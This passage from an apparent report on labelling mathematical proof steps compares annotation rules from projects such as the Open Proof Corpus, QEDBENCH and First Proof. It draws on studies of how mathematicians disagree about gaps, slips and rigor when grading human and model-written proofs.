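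The rule is easy to apply, but it makes the labeller supply the proof that the writer left out and then gives the writer credit for it. It is also in some tension with the same instructions' ban on unfounded leaps. A labeller can often confirm that a leap reaches a true conclusion, and the instructions don't specify whether that is enough when the writer hasn't used a word like "similarly".

One label in Hard2Verify suggests that the experts wanted more than a true conclusion. A step in a solution by Claude Sonnet 4 relied on Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how evenly the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples are spread. The annotators objected that the justification should specify the estimate and the choice of n. They had also found a missing case, so it isn't clear whether they would have failed the step for its thin justification alone.

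Other projects are stricter. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) flags "similarly" or "by symmetry" when the claimed similarity is invalid or not established. A labeller for Pandit and colleagues can pass such a step after privately confirming the similarity, but under this policy the writer may still have failed to establish it. A prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells a model to look for phrases such as "it is clear that" before a non-trivial result, "by induction" without the induction, and "the argument extends" without a proof. The model must then decide whether the step would need more justification in a competition submission. This specifies which reader the proof must satisfy, but it assumes that competition graders agree.

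### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed instructions about omissions. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. A proof counts as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. Judges take off about one point for a small, easily fixed calculation error, a missed special case that is easy to settle, or a skipped step that follows without much reasoning or manual work.

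Four faults make a proof incorrect:

- it calls a step trivial when the reason is not immediately obvious;
- it omits heavy algebra, even if it outlines the method;
- it generalises from a pattern without describing the pattern rigorously or proving the relevant properties;
- it cites a source or theorem that does not exist or that a judge can't immediately find online.

These rules settle more cases than any of the philosophical accounts. The solution with "clearly" before its claim of divisibility by 5 probably fails, since most people would need a moment's work to see why the claim is true. Steps 2 and 3 of the shorter proof seem to skip steps that follow without much reasoning. If a judge took off one point for each, the proof would score 5 and pass. One more deduction, perhaps for the stray k in step 4, would make it fail, even though no single step would be enough to fail it. So rules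 for marking whole proofs can't be used directly to label individual steps.

Dekoninck and colleagues also told judges how to treat doubtful omissions. Judges had to assume that a model that called a step trivial did not know how to derive it. In the prompt, Dekoninck and colleagues instructed the models to explain every step carefully, not to skip calculations, and to admit when they could not prove something. They also warned the models that judges would take an unexplained step as one the model could not explain. Judges therefore used a presumption to answer B's question about what the writer had in mind, and the presumption is fair in the sense that the models were warned of it.

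Taken literally, however, the presumption conflicts with the one-point penalty. The instructions apply it to "any violation" of the rule against skipping steps, which includes skipping an easy step. A strict judge could therefore conclude that the writer of step 3 does not know about coprime numbers and fail the proof, while a lenient judge would take off one point. The list of small penalties suggests that Dekoninck and colleagues intended the lenient reading.

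Two judges graded roughly a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and traced most to errors that one judge had overlooked, which clearer instructions would not have prevented. This is some evidence that a detailed rule can remove most disputes about omissions. But the judges helped write the rule, revised it after a pilot with about 300 proofs, and shared a background in olympiads. Other judges given the same rule might agree less often.

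### Citing a theorem

Projects agree most closely about known theorems. Dekoninck and colleagues allow any theorem that has a Wikipedia article and that a judge can find immediately. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* accepts a well-known theorem cited without proof. Pandit and colleagues require the labeller to check that the theorem's conditions hold. The n³ − n proof can cite Fermat's little theorem under all three standards, because the theorem is famous and 3 is prime, as the theorem requires.

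The Wikipedia test takes little effort, and two labellers will nearly always get the same result. But Dekoninck and colleagues gave the models a somewhat narrower rule than they gave the judges, because they also told the models that using results from papers not taught in high school or early undergraduate courses would earn a grade of zero. Faltings's theorem, a deep result about rational points on curves, has a Wikipedia article but is well beyond such courses. A model that cited it would seem to break its own instructions but satisfy the judge's.

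None of these tests covers a cited theorem that directly gives the result to be proved. If the task is to prove that 7 divides n⁷ − n, a solver can write "by Fermat's little theorem" and stop. The theorem is famous, its condition holds, and the solver applies it correctly, but the exercise is just the theorem with p = 7. Olympiad graders have disputed such uses of classical theorems.

### Claims that could be false

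Whether a missing justification counts as an error can also depend on the kind of sentence. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) examined 90 solutions that had the right final answer but in which a model had flagged a step as wrong. It counted a flag as correct if the step contained a clear logical or mathematical mistake or an "unjustified falsifiable statement". By this standard, 40 of the 90 flags (44.4%) were correct. The rest were on sound reasoning, plans and restatements of the problem, or text badly split into steps.

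The word "falsifiable" usefully exempts sentences such as "let's break the problem down", which make no claim that could be false. But it does not separate large gaps from small ones. "Three consecutive integers include a multiple of 3" is falsifiable, and step 2 does not justify it, so a literal reader would mark the step as an error. The same reader would have to mark "2 and 3 are coprime" as an error if step 3 stated it without proof. The researchers probably didn't apply their rule so strictly. Both of their published examples of errors are false statements, but they do not report how many of the 40 errors were true statements without support.

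*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* instead uses the size of the gap to decide whether it is an error. A gap is critical if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader cannot fill it by standard methods. Unproved side remarks and omitted routine algebra do not count. This is close to Hamami's account but adds the condition that the rest of the proof must depend on the step.

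The competent-reader test works well for research mathematics and badly for exercises. A solution may depend entirely on the claim that 5 divides n⁵ − n, but leaving out the proof is not a critical gap, because any competent reader can check five remainders. By the same test, leaving out the entire proof that 6 divides n³ − n would not be a critical gap either, since a competent reader could fill it in. The policy partly corrects for this. Its examples of critical gaps include an essential formula asserted without derivation, when the derivation is non-trivial and the claim is not standard. But the policy again leaves the labeller to decide whether checking five remainders is "non-trivial".

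### The case for marking an unproved truth

The best reason to mark unproved truths as errors is that accepting them rewards a model for bluffing. Suppose that a model's "clearly" claims are true 95% of the time and its written-out arguments are free of errors 80% of the time. If labellers mark only false statements as errors, "clearly" claims get credit in 95 cases out of 100 and written-out arguments in 80, so a model trained on those labels learns to leave the arguments out. If labellers also reject unsupported "clearly" claims, those claims get no credit, while written-out arguments still get credit in 80 cases out of 100.

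The incentive is worst on proof problems, where a model can restate the given conclusion and surround it with true, relevant facts without ever connecting them. Nathanson (2009), in *Desperately seeking mathematical proof*, asks why a random sequence of true statements is not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A labeller who looks only for false statements has no grounds to reject such a sequence.

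Bluffing also hides real mistakes. When a writer asserts a lemma with "clearly" instead of a proof, the labeller has to work out whether it is true, which on hard problems may mean proving it. Referees in First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, found that AI-written proofs tend to pass quickly over the hardest steps, where a labeller most needs the argument.

### The case against

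The opposing case starts from the fact that every written proof omits something. *ProofGap* (2026) breaks 3,015 worked exercises in calculus and analysis into 26,116 separate claims that a formal proof would have to establish, an average of 8.66 per exercise. It calls these claims "proof gaps", but they are places where a reader has to see that something follows, not faults in the solutions.

A justification added to fill a gap tends to need justification itself. B could ask the writer of step 3 to add that 3 is prime and does not divide 2, and therefore divides a. That inference uses Euclid's lemma, that a prime dividing a product divides one of the factors. The lemma's proof relies on facts about division with remainder. B will stop asking long before the axioms, at a point that depends on what B expects a reader to know. A labeller who claims to reject all unproved truths is therefore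 rejecting only those that some reader would question, without saying who that reader is.

Nathanson, whose question about the Riemann hypothesis seemed to favour strictness, also writes that there is nothing improper about gaps in proofs and no reason to doubt that a competent reader can fill most of them. He concedes in the same passage that proofs are therefore incomplete and sometimes wrong. Mathematicians accept that risk because complete proofs would be unreadable.

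Strict labels also cause problems. If "incorrect" covers both a false equation and a missing remark about coprime numbers, a process reward model trained on the labels gives both a low score, and a developer can't tell from the score which problem a step has. Training against such a model would also encourage padding, which would give solutions more sentences to check and more chances for error.

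Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they appear to. Labellers can prevent bluffing by refusing credit only when the writer omits what the task was meant to test. The fact that all proofs have gaps doesn't excuse "clearly 5 divides it too", because hardly any reader of that exercise would want the argument left out. The two arguments do conflict over omissions like those in steps 2 and 3, which are small for most readers but close to the point of the exercise.

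### Where a rule is enough

A rule can settle most uses of "similarly", because the labeller can check whether the earlier argument carries over. If it does not, the step is wrong even when its conclusion is true. A project still has to decide whether to count the step as correct when the labeller can confirm the similarity but the writer has not explained it.

A rule can settle most citations too. It could require that the cited theorem be well known and that its conditions hold, and forbid citing the exercise itself or a theorem that contains it as a special case. Labellers could still disagree about some citations, such as Fermat's little theorem in the n³ − n exercise, because it supplies the divisibility by 3, which is the harder half of the proof.

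In extreme cases, a labeller can tell whether an omission hides the main difficulty by crossing out the unsupported claim and seeing what remains. In the solution about n⁵ − n, only a factorisation and the result of the previous exercise remain, so the writer has proved nothing new about divisibility. If a solution only states the theorem, nothing remains. The test is harder to apply to longer proofs because several steps may share the difficulty, and then the labeller has to know what the problem was meant to test.

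Steps 2 and 3 can't be labeled without knowing the intended reader, so the instructions need to name one. If they name an olympiad grader, A is probably right to pass both steps. If they name a student in the first week of a course on divisibility, B has a good case for rejecting both, since such a student may not know either fact. Naming "a mathematician" would help only if mathematicians largely agree about how much a proof has to explain.

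## Do mathematicians share one standard of rigor?

The philosopher Jodi Azzouni wrote in 2004 that mathematicians are "so good at agreeing with one another" about whether a proof establishes its theorem. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) disputes this, arguing that standards of rigor have changed over time, mathematicians differ in competence, and some arguments contain mistakes. Several research teams have tested whether mathematicians agree by giving several of them the same argument and comparing their verdicts.

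### A calculus proof and 109 verdicts

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The argument used substitutions and limits to reach the familiar result that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c. Hanna and Larvor report in *As Thurston Says?* that 80 of them (73%) judged the argument invalid and 29 (27%) judged it valid. Two of these mathematicians picked at random would agree only about 61% of the time.

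An argument of this type, though not necessarily the one in the study, can start from the rule for other powers. If x is positive and k is not −1, the integral of tᵏ from 1 to x is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1). As k approaches −1, this fraction approaches ln x and tᵏ approaches 1/t, so the integral of 1/t from 1 to x is ln x. Every statement here is true, but the last inference assumes without proof that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. That is false for some functions but true here because tᵏ approaches 1/t uniformly, meaning that the largest difference between them from 1 to x shrinks to zero. The omission resembles the one in step 3 of the n³ − n proof, since the writer may be relying on a rule that covers this case or on a broader rule that is false.

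Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the study's proof. They may ask for less justification, or pure mathematicians may be better at spotting this sort of flaw. The difference alone doesn't show which is true.

The mathematicians who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it. This difference is not very informative, because someone who rejects a proof can point to a fault, while someone who accepts it knows only that they haven't found one. The mathematicians also rejected the proof for three different reasons, so those who called it invalid did not necessarily agree about what was wrong.

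Inglis and colleagues then showed the mathematicians who had accepted the proof a reason that others had given for rejecting it. Most kept their verdict. If they had accepted the proof only because they had missed the flaw, many should have changed their minds. Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

Hanna and Larvor think this conclusion is premature. Nobody knows how carefully the participants read the proof, and people tend to find an argument sound when they already believe its conclusion. The 29 may also have meant that they could turn the text into a valid argument themselves. In that case, all 109 might accept the same definition of validity and disagree only about whether this proof meets it. In *Mathematical proof*, a talk on the study, Giaquinto (2016) also argued that the data do not rule out an objective standard,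 though he thought they exposed a major weakness in Azzouni's position.

These replies support a shared definition of validity better than a shared standard of rigor. Suppose one mathematician accepts a text with gaps because they could fill them, and another wants the writer to fill them. Both may well agree that a proof is valid when every inference in it holds, but they still disagree about how much the writer has to put on the page, which is what a labeller has to decide.

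A better objection is that participants read the proof carelessly. Their refusal to change their verdicts makes this less likely, but some may have been reluctant to reverse themselves. The study also used only one proof, so it can't show how often mathematicians disagree in general. Nobody seems to have repeated it with the same proof, and Inglis's publication list included no replication as of January 2026.

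### Ordinary proofs and unusual ones

The closest thing to a follow-up is Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*. They asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, summarise the results:

| Argument | Mathematicians who judged it valid |
|---|---|
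| Two typical textbook proofs | over 98% |
| A computer-assisted proof | 62% |
| A purely visual proof | 39% |
| An argument from examples alone | none |

The respondents regarded the visual and computer-assisted proofs as atypical. They also knew that many other mathematicians might not share their verdicts, which they saw as dependent on context. People who think a colleague has made a mistake don't usually talk this way, so these disagreements seem to reflect different standards.

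*Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* (Weber, 2015) reports a survey in which 108 mathematicians judged four arguments. Weber told them to assume that every statement was true and every calculation correct, so that they would judge only the kind of reasoning. In one argument, a student checked that 1², 3² and 5² are odd and was convinced that the pattern would continue. The mathematicians largely agreed about this argument and about a typical proof, but disagreed about the other two. Overlooked false statements can't explain the disagreement, because the mathematicians had been told to assume there were none. The same instructions probably discouraged them from looking for missing steps, so the survey provides little evidence about gaps.

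Mathematicians disagree about whether even a single inference can rest on a picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* describes a range of views. At one extreme, a proof consists only of sentences, so diagrams have no place in it. On a more moderate view, a diagram can carry information that the reasoning needs. Hanna and Larvor describe an experiment in which professors judged inferences from graphs in an undergraduate class. Very few accepted an inference that depends on the exact shape of the curve, such as reading off a graph that x − sin x always increases. A little more than half accepted inferences that would still hold if the drawing were slightly distorted, such as concluding that a curve already known to be increasing crosses the axis only once. Two of these professors would disagree about half the time when judging a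 step of the second kind.

Weber and Czocher's results are good evidence that mathematicians nearly always agree about typical textbook proofs. But mathematicians can also disagree about proofs that aren't exotic. The calculus proof divided the 109 mathematicians, although it used neither a picture nor a computer. Agreement is also easier on a textbook proof because its author has usually worked out how much detail a reader needs. Solutions by language models often use textbook methods but leave out details that a textbook would include.

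Mathematicians are much more reliable than undergraduates at rejecting arguments with clear mistakes. According to *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), Inglis and Alcock had both groups judge arguments, some with clear mistakes and some of debatable validity. Every mathematician rejected the arguments with clear mistakes, while the undergraduates did so about half the time. The two groups' verdicts on the debatable arguments did not differ significantly. Hiring experts should therefore remove many labelling mistakes, but there is less reason to expect it to settle how much justification is enough.

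### "Thus 3 divides n"

Surveys show little about how people reached their verdicts. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) had eight mathematicians think aloud as they read arguments. He told them that the first four came from students in an introductory course on proof. All four were meant to show that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n.

The mathematicians unanimously rejected two of the arguments. Seven accepted a third, which the eighth rejected because its opening lines were awkward. The remaining argument went, in essence:

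1. Let n² = 3x, where x is an integer.
2. Then n·n = 3x.
3. Thus 3 divides n.

Five of eight mathematicians judged a student's proof invalid, two judged it valid, and one could not decide. They disagreed about the last step, which concludes that 3 divides a number because 3 divides its square. This follows because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. The same step would fail for 4, which divides 6² but not 6. The student did not mention the rule about primes.

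All eight mathematicians saw that this rule would fill the gap, and none doubted the conclusion. They disagreed about whether the student was entitled to use the rule. One rejected the proof, reasoning that the class must not know the rule yet because the exercise would be silly if they did. Another thought the proof was mathematically correct but unacceptable from students who hadn't yet proved the rule. The undecided mathematician wanted to know whether the student had seen the theorem. Weber thought the mathematicians found the task underspecified.

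Weber's study is the clearest evidence that careful experts can label the same step differently without any of them making a mistake. But it also suggests that some apparent differences in standards come from different guesses about context. The mathematician who rejected the proof and the one who could not decide seem to have applied the same rule, that students may use only what their course has established. They made different assumptions about the course, and might have agreed if Weber had given them the syllabus. The study can't show how often this happens, because it covered only eight mathematicians from one regional university and one disputed step.

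The other arguments were harder and supposedly came from mathematicians. The participants who reached a verdict on them always agreed, but not everyone reached one. Four accepted a proof about odd perfect numbers, three declined to judge it, and one called it "probably valid". If a labelling form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", labellers like the last four have to guess, and their guesses will look like disagreements about rigor.

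Mathematicians could also agree on a claim without checking it thoroughly. The participants assessed 225 claims, accepting 122 immediately and another 77 after some thought. In 19 of those 77 cases, they relied only on examples. One mathematician accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a after trying a = 2. The claim is true because 3² leaves remainder 1, but two labellers who checked it this way would agree without either having verified it.

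### The same proof from a colleague and from a student

Weber also asked the eight mathematicians whether they would check a student's proof in the same way as a mathematician's. Six said no. Three would allow the student less leeway, and four would be quicker to assume that a dubious claim was wrong. In Weber's experiment, however, the arguments presented as students' work were also easier, so Weber could not separate the effect of the supposed author from the effect of the difficulty of the mathematics.

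In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) wrote a complete and an incomplete proof of each of three elementary propositions. The incomplete versions left out small pieces, such as definitions of new variables. Nine mathematicians at one American university read the incomplete proofs first as a colleague's lecture material and then as a student's work. Most accepted the proofs when they were presented as a colleague's and were more critical of the same texts when they were presented as a student's.

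The mathematicians gave two kinds of reason, which have different consequences for labelling. The first was trust: one mathematician said they read a colleague's proof assuming it was correct, and would suspect an error in the student's notes before suspecting the colleague. A labeller who reasons this way uses the author's identity as evidence about whether the mathematics is correct. The second was the purpose of the proof. A lecturer may leave a gap so that students will think about it, whereas a student has to show that they can fill it. In this case the author's identity changes the standard, even if the labeller is certain that the step is true.

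One mathematician did not mind a student's jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", reasoning that nobody would write it without understanding it. The judges for the Open Proof Corpus, however, had to presume that a model which calls a step trivial does not know how to derive it. One labeller could therefore accept the jump while another marks it as an error, even though both know it is valid.

The design makes the size of the effect hard to measure. Every participant saw the colleague's version first, so some of the later criticism may have come from a second reading. Participants commented on correctness and teaching quality for the colleague's proof, but for the student's they also gave a score out of ten, which encourages people to look for reasons to take off points. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign each mathematician one of the two versions and ask everyone the same question.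 Still, the participants' explanations make it unlikely that reading order explains the whole effect.

The mathematicians also considered the context of a proof. Three would overlook gaps in an examination that they would penalise in homework. One of these three would also accept one of the incomplete proofs from a student of real analysis, but less willingly from a beginner. Davies, Miller and Infante also report that Weber and Czocher's participants tolerated gaps less in a proof of a new result than in one meant for recreation, and considered whether the intended reader could bridge the gap. They also describe research by Lew and Mejía-Ramos in which mathematicians held textbook proofs to a higher standard of rigor than students' proofs. It would therefore be wrong to tell labellers simply that mathematicians read students' work most strictly.

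Mathematicians can score the same proof very differently even when they know a student wrote it. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), four professors gave seven undergraduate proofs scores out of ten. Their scores differed by at least three points on more than half of the proofs. Although they knew the writers were students, they still had to judge how serious each error was and what thinking had led to it.

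### A shared idea of proof without a shared threshold

Mathematicians seem to share a general idea of what a proof is. Davies, Alcock and Jones collected explanations of the word "proof", each of at most 40 words, from 130 students and 45 mathematicians. Another 29 mathematicians compared the explanations in pairs and picked the better of each. When the researchers split these judges randomly into two groups, the groups' rankings typically correlated at 0.68, compared with 0.39 for judges without mathematical training. But two people can both like the explanation "each step follows logically from the previous ones" and disagree about whether step 3 of the n³ − n proof follows.

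Weber's survey of 108 mathematicians suggests why a general definition doesn't settle such cases. Weber asked them to imagine a respected colleague telling them that Smith had proved a conjecture. On average, they thought there was a 78% chance that they could fill every gap in Smith's proof, and only 13% were sure they could. So these mathematicians usually expect a proof to meet Hamami's test, on which a proof is rigorous if a typical reader can fill its gaps, but they don't all treat this as guaranteed. Tanswell (2024), in *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, argues more generally that no single model captures everything rigor is supposed to do.

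Such differences arguably rarely matter in research. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* examines several famous disputes over alleged gaps and finds most of them superficial. For example, Shing-Tung Yau claimed that Grigori Perelman's preprints contained substantial gaps, but he accepted Perelman's strategy and held that others had since filled the gaps, so the dispute was about credit. Researchers can settle a dispute like this because they have time to write out the missing argument. Its absence from the first version then matters little to them, but a labeller has to judge that version.

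Mathematicians agree about ordinary, complete proofs and clear mistakes, but they lack a common threshold for how much a writer may omit. Some of the disagreement in the calculus study may come from hasty reading, but most of those who accepted the proof stood by it after seeing an objection. In Weber's interviews, all eight mathematicians noticed the gap and still disagreed. Much of the variation comes from different assumptions about the writer and the reader, though the professors' scores suggest that some would remain even if everyone made the same assumptions.

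### Expert labellers

If a project replaced all its labellers with research mathematicians, disputes over wrong algebra in short solutions would mostly disappear. Disputes like the one over step 3 would remain, because its missing remark about coprime numbers is very similar to the missing remark about primes that divided Weber's eight mathematicians. Experts would also still disagree about steps that rely on a graph or a computer calculation, and would sometimes lack the time to judge a difficult step.

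Adding more experts would not necessarily settle whether a step is correct. If labellers split over a step as the 109 mathematicians split over the calculus proof, three labellers would all agree only about 41% of the time. Their majority vote would mark the step incorrect about 83% of the time and correct the other 17%, depending on who was in the group. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the proof, so the result would also depend on which departments the project recruited from.

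Naming the intended reader removes some of this variation, but the author matters too. When the author is a language model, which is neither a colleague nor a student, A may treat it as a colleague, try to complete step 3, and pass it, while B may treat it as a student and want to see the reason. Neither is likely to write this assumption down, so someone who compares the labels later will see only that two experts disagree.

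Instructions can supply the assumption. One project might use the instruction "Treat the solution as homework from a first course on divisibility. The student may use the rule about coprime divisors but must state it." Another might use "Treat the solution as a note from one number theorist to another, and pass any step that the reader could justify at once." Step 3 fails under the first instruction and passes under the second. The first specifies which results the student may use and whether the student must state them, because neither follows from the author being a student.

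Such instructions still leave some judgment to the labeller. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. Although competition solutions have a familiar kind of author and reader, a contestant and a grader, Ma and colleagues gave the experts a marking scheme for each problem because they considered partial credit highly subjective and inconsistent without one.

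## When does a slip in notation or wording count as an error?

Specifying who the reader is may settle the disagreement over step 3 of the n³ − n proof, but it helps little with step 4, "So 6 divides k³ − k, as required." A beginner and a number theorist would both understand that step despite the stray k. A and B disagree about whether to label the sentence as written or as the writer evidently meant it.

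### Four kinds of slip

Slips differ mainly in what they do to the rest of the solution. Here are four kinds, each with a two-line example:

1. A typo that any reader repairs: "The factors are n − 1, n and n + 1. Their product, (n − 1)n(n + 2), is n³ − n."
2. A symbol with two meanings: "Let a and b be even, so a = 2k and b = 2k. Then a + b is even."
3. A false side remark that nothing depends on: "For n ≥ 1, 6 divides n³ − n, which is also positive. Hence 3 divides n³ − n."
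4. A slip that a later step inherits: "n⁵ − n = (n³ − n)(n² − 1). Both factors are multiples of n − 1, so (n − 1)² divides n⁵ − n."

All four are wrong if taken literally. The typo makes an equation false. Using k twice forces a and b to be equal, so the argument covers only that case. The side remark fails at n = 1, where n³ − n is 0. In the last example, the second factor should be n² + 1, and the conclusion is false for n = 4 because 9 does not divide 1,020.

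A labeller often has to read on to tell which kind a slip is. If the last example had used n² + 1 in the next line, the minus sign would have been a typo. If the second had continued "so a + b = 4k, and 4 divides it", the double use of k would have produced a false result, since 2 + 4 = 6, which is not divisible by 4. A process reward model that scores each step from only the text so far may have to score the slip before later steps show whether it matters.

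With only "correct" and "incorrect" to choose from, A and B will label the first three examples differently, and both have a good reason. If A passes the typo, people who use the labels won't know that the solution contains a false equation, but if B fails it, the step gets the same label as an invalid argument.

Counting harmless slips as errors can greatly change a checker's score. Suppose 1,000 steps include 30 that are invalid and 40 with harmless slips. A checker that finds every invalid step but ignores the slips catches all 30 errors if labellers like A write the answer key, but only 30 of 70, or 43%, if labellers like B write it.

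### Every error, or only the ones that matter

Some instructions favour B. Pandit and colleagues require labellers to document even minor errors. The grading prompt in *AdvancedMathBench* requires a list of specific issues, which must be empty if the proof is fully correct. A grader who lists the stray k therefore can't call the n³ − n proof fully correct.

The rubric in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train a model for olympiad problems, favours A. Graders deduct no points from a complete solution for harmless notation issues, a typo whose intent is unambiguous, or an unused remark, even a false one. They would therefore deduct nothing for the remark that n³ − n is positive, though it is an error under Yeadon and colleagues' rule.

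A complete record is useful because a developer can discard minor errors later but can't recover errors that nobody wrote down. To discard the minor errors, though, the developer has to know which ones they are, and the label "incorrect" doesn't distinguish them from serious errors.

A strict reader can also object to things that specialists don't regard as faults. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a problem about Lie groups (groups of continuous symmetries) where specialists conventionally assume that the groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. Not all Lie groups are linear, so a model checking a proof step by step could easily report the assumption as a flaw. One of the proofs also contained a well-hidden fatal error, and the harmless convention could distract the checker from it.

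The lenient instruction has its own weakness, because labellers must judge what counts as "harmless" and "unambiguous". Two labellers could pass step 4 for different reasons, one reading k as a typo for n and the other as a new name for any integer. The sentence is true on both readings, but strictly speaking the writer's intent is ambiguous.

### Grades of severity

A project can avoid choosing between these instructions by having people record how serious each fault is. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 model-written proofs of university-level theorems. Its 48 expert graders had at least taken doctoral courses in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and could give a proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. An expository oversight lowers the score to 0.9, and a fundamental logical failure lowers it to 0.25. Graders also marked where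 the errors were. Two experts graded each problem's proofs where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

On this scale, A might give the n³ − n proof 1 for step 4 and B might give it 0.9, a much smaller disagreement than "correct" against "incorrect". The difference doesn't affect the pass rate, because Gonzalez and colleagues count 0.9 or more as a pass. But if B thought the slip deserved 0.75, the proof would pass with A and fail with B, even though the two scores would still be fairly close.

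Other scales base the grade on how much repair a proof needs. In *PACE* (2026), a proof earns 5 or 6 points out of 7 if it establishes the core result but has "localized, repairable gaps". The rubric in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* distinguishes gaps that can be filled in a few lines without a new idea from gaps that need real mathematical work but don't invalidate the rest of the proof.

A single scale can also give different faults the same grade. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), judges rated computer-algebra code as "Partial" if it had a few seemingly recoverable errors or if it verified only part of the proof. Someone who sees only the rating can't tell whether the code had errors or was incomplete.

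Severity also depends on the grading standard. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* has one policy for olympiad solutions and another for expert-level ones. Suppose a solution states a difficult lemma and sketches a plausible approach to proving it, but doesn't carry out the proof. This is a substantial fault under the olympiad policy because a nontrivial argument is missing, but a minor one under the expert-level policy unless someone has verified a reason why the approach fails.

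The expert-level policy's test for actual mistakes works well on slips. It counts a local mistake as minor if someone can correct or delete it without changing the core proof. In the first example, correcting n + 2 to n + 1 leaves the proof intact. In the second, changing b to 2m gives a + b = 2(k + m), which is still even. The side remark in the third can be deleted. Correcting the minus sign in the fourth removes the reason for the next line, so that slip is serious. In step 4, changing k to n affects nothing.

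### The second batch of First Proof

The most detailed public record of experts grading faults by severity comes from First Proof, which uses research problems that mathematicians have solved without yet publishing the solutions. For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten problems to four AI systems. One system failed to produce an output for one problem, which left 39 solutions. Thirty expert referees met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade them without knowing which system had written which. Each solution had two or three referees, who gave one of four verdicts:

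- essentially flawless, if any complaints are only about style;
- minor revisions, if there are a few errors that someone can readily correct;
- major revisions, if the strategy is sound but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work;
- reject, if it isn't clear that anyone could save the approach.

An editorial board then used the referees' recommendations to reach one verdict on each solution. It rated 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected the other 19.

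Some referees asked the editors where the boundaries lay. The editors told them to treat a mathematical error or gap as minor if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction, and as major otherwise. The editors also said that a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations.

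The floor mattered because the editors' summaries of the 12 solutions with minor revisions are mostly about exposition, notation and citations. One solution to a problem about Möbius bands followed a published paper almost line by line in places and reused its labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this at once. The solution received a verdict of minor revisions because its mathematics was right.

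Solutions with slips like those above received different verdicts from the referees. One solution used the word "admissible" without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition in the problem statement and found the argument correct on that reading, and the verdict was minor revisions. Another solution, which called the same quantity "maj" in some places and "m" in others, also got minor revisions. But all three referees of a third solution rated it essentially flawless, though it left some notation undefined. The solution with "admissible" had other faults, including excessive length, so the undefined word may not explain its lower rating.

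The size of a slip on the page is a poor guide to its severity, as two wrong citations show. A solution to the Möbius band problem credited Michael Sadowsky with a smooth surface, although his construction has only a continuous first derivative. Other authors published a smooth one in 1977, so the writer needed only to change the reference, and the referees did not lower the grade. A solution to a problem about random processes cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that it may fail on a set of measure zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem, and all three referees recommended rejection.

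Both writers claimed more than their source had proved. The first claim was available elsewhere, and the second was most of what the problem asked for. A labeller who didn't know the field could easily have given both claims the same label.

### Where the referees differed

The editors' summaries describe one clear split over exposition. Two referees of a solution in computability theory agreed that its mathematics was correct. One asked for minor revisions, only because some statements were hard to understand. The other gave a higher grade, calling the solution essentially flawless, despite noting that a passage outlining the strategy was misleading at best and possibly false. The proof did not rely on that passage.

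Another split was over the mathematics in a solution about matroids, which are abstract models of linear dependence. The solution relied on a supposedly known fact, but one of its citations proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They spent a long time on it and found some ideas for a proof. They agreed that there was a gap and roughly how large it was, but debated whether the solution deserved major revisions or rejection. The board rejected it.

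The summaries describe no comparable split over citations. Referees often complained strongly about missing ones, but the floor limited how much they could mark down correct mathematics for a citation fault. If some referees had been free to reject for plagiarism, as journals do, they would probably have disagreed more.

A similar split had already appeared over the first batch, ten problems that *First Proof* (2026) released in February without formal grading. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) collected expert opinions on solutions by their own Google DeepMind system. They took "correct" to mean publishable after minor revisions. For Problem 8, in symplectic geometry, five of seven experts called the solution correct and two called it incomplete. Both groups included specialists and mathematicians from neighbouring fields, so familiarity with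 the subject doesn't fully explain the split.

None of the seven experts reported an error, and most found parts of the argument vague. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics and differed over what "publishable after minor revisions" means. The team had an interest in that conclusion because it makes the two dissenting verdicts look less damaging. But one dissenting comment they quote does ask for more detail at a particular step rather than alleging a mistake.

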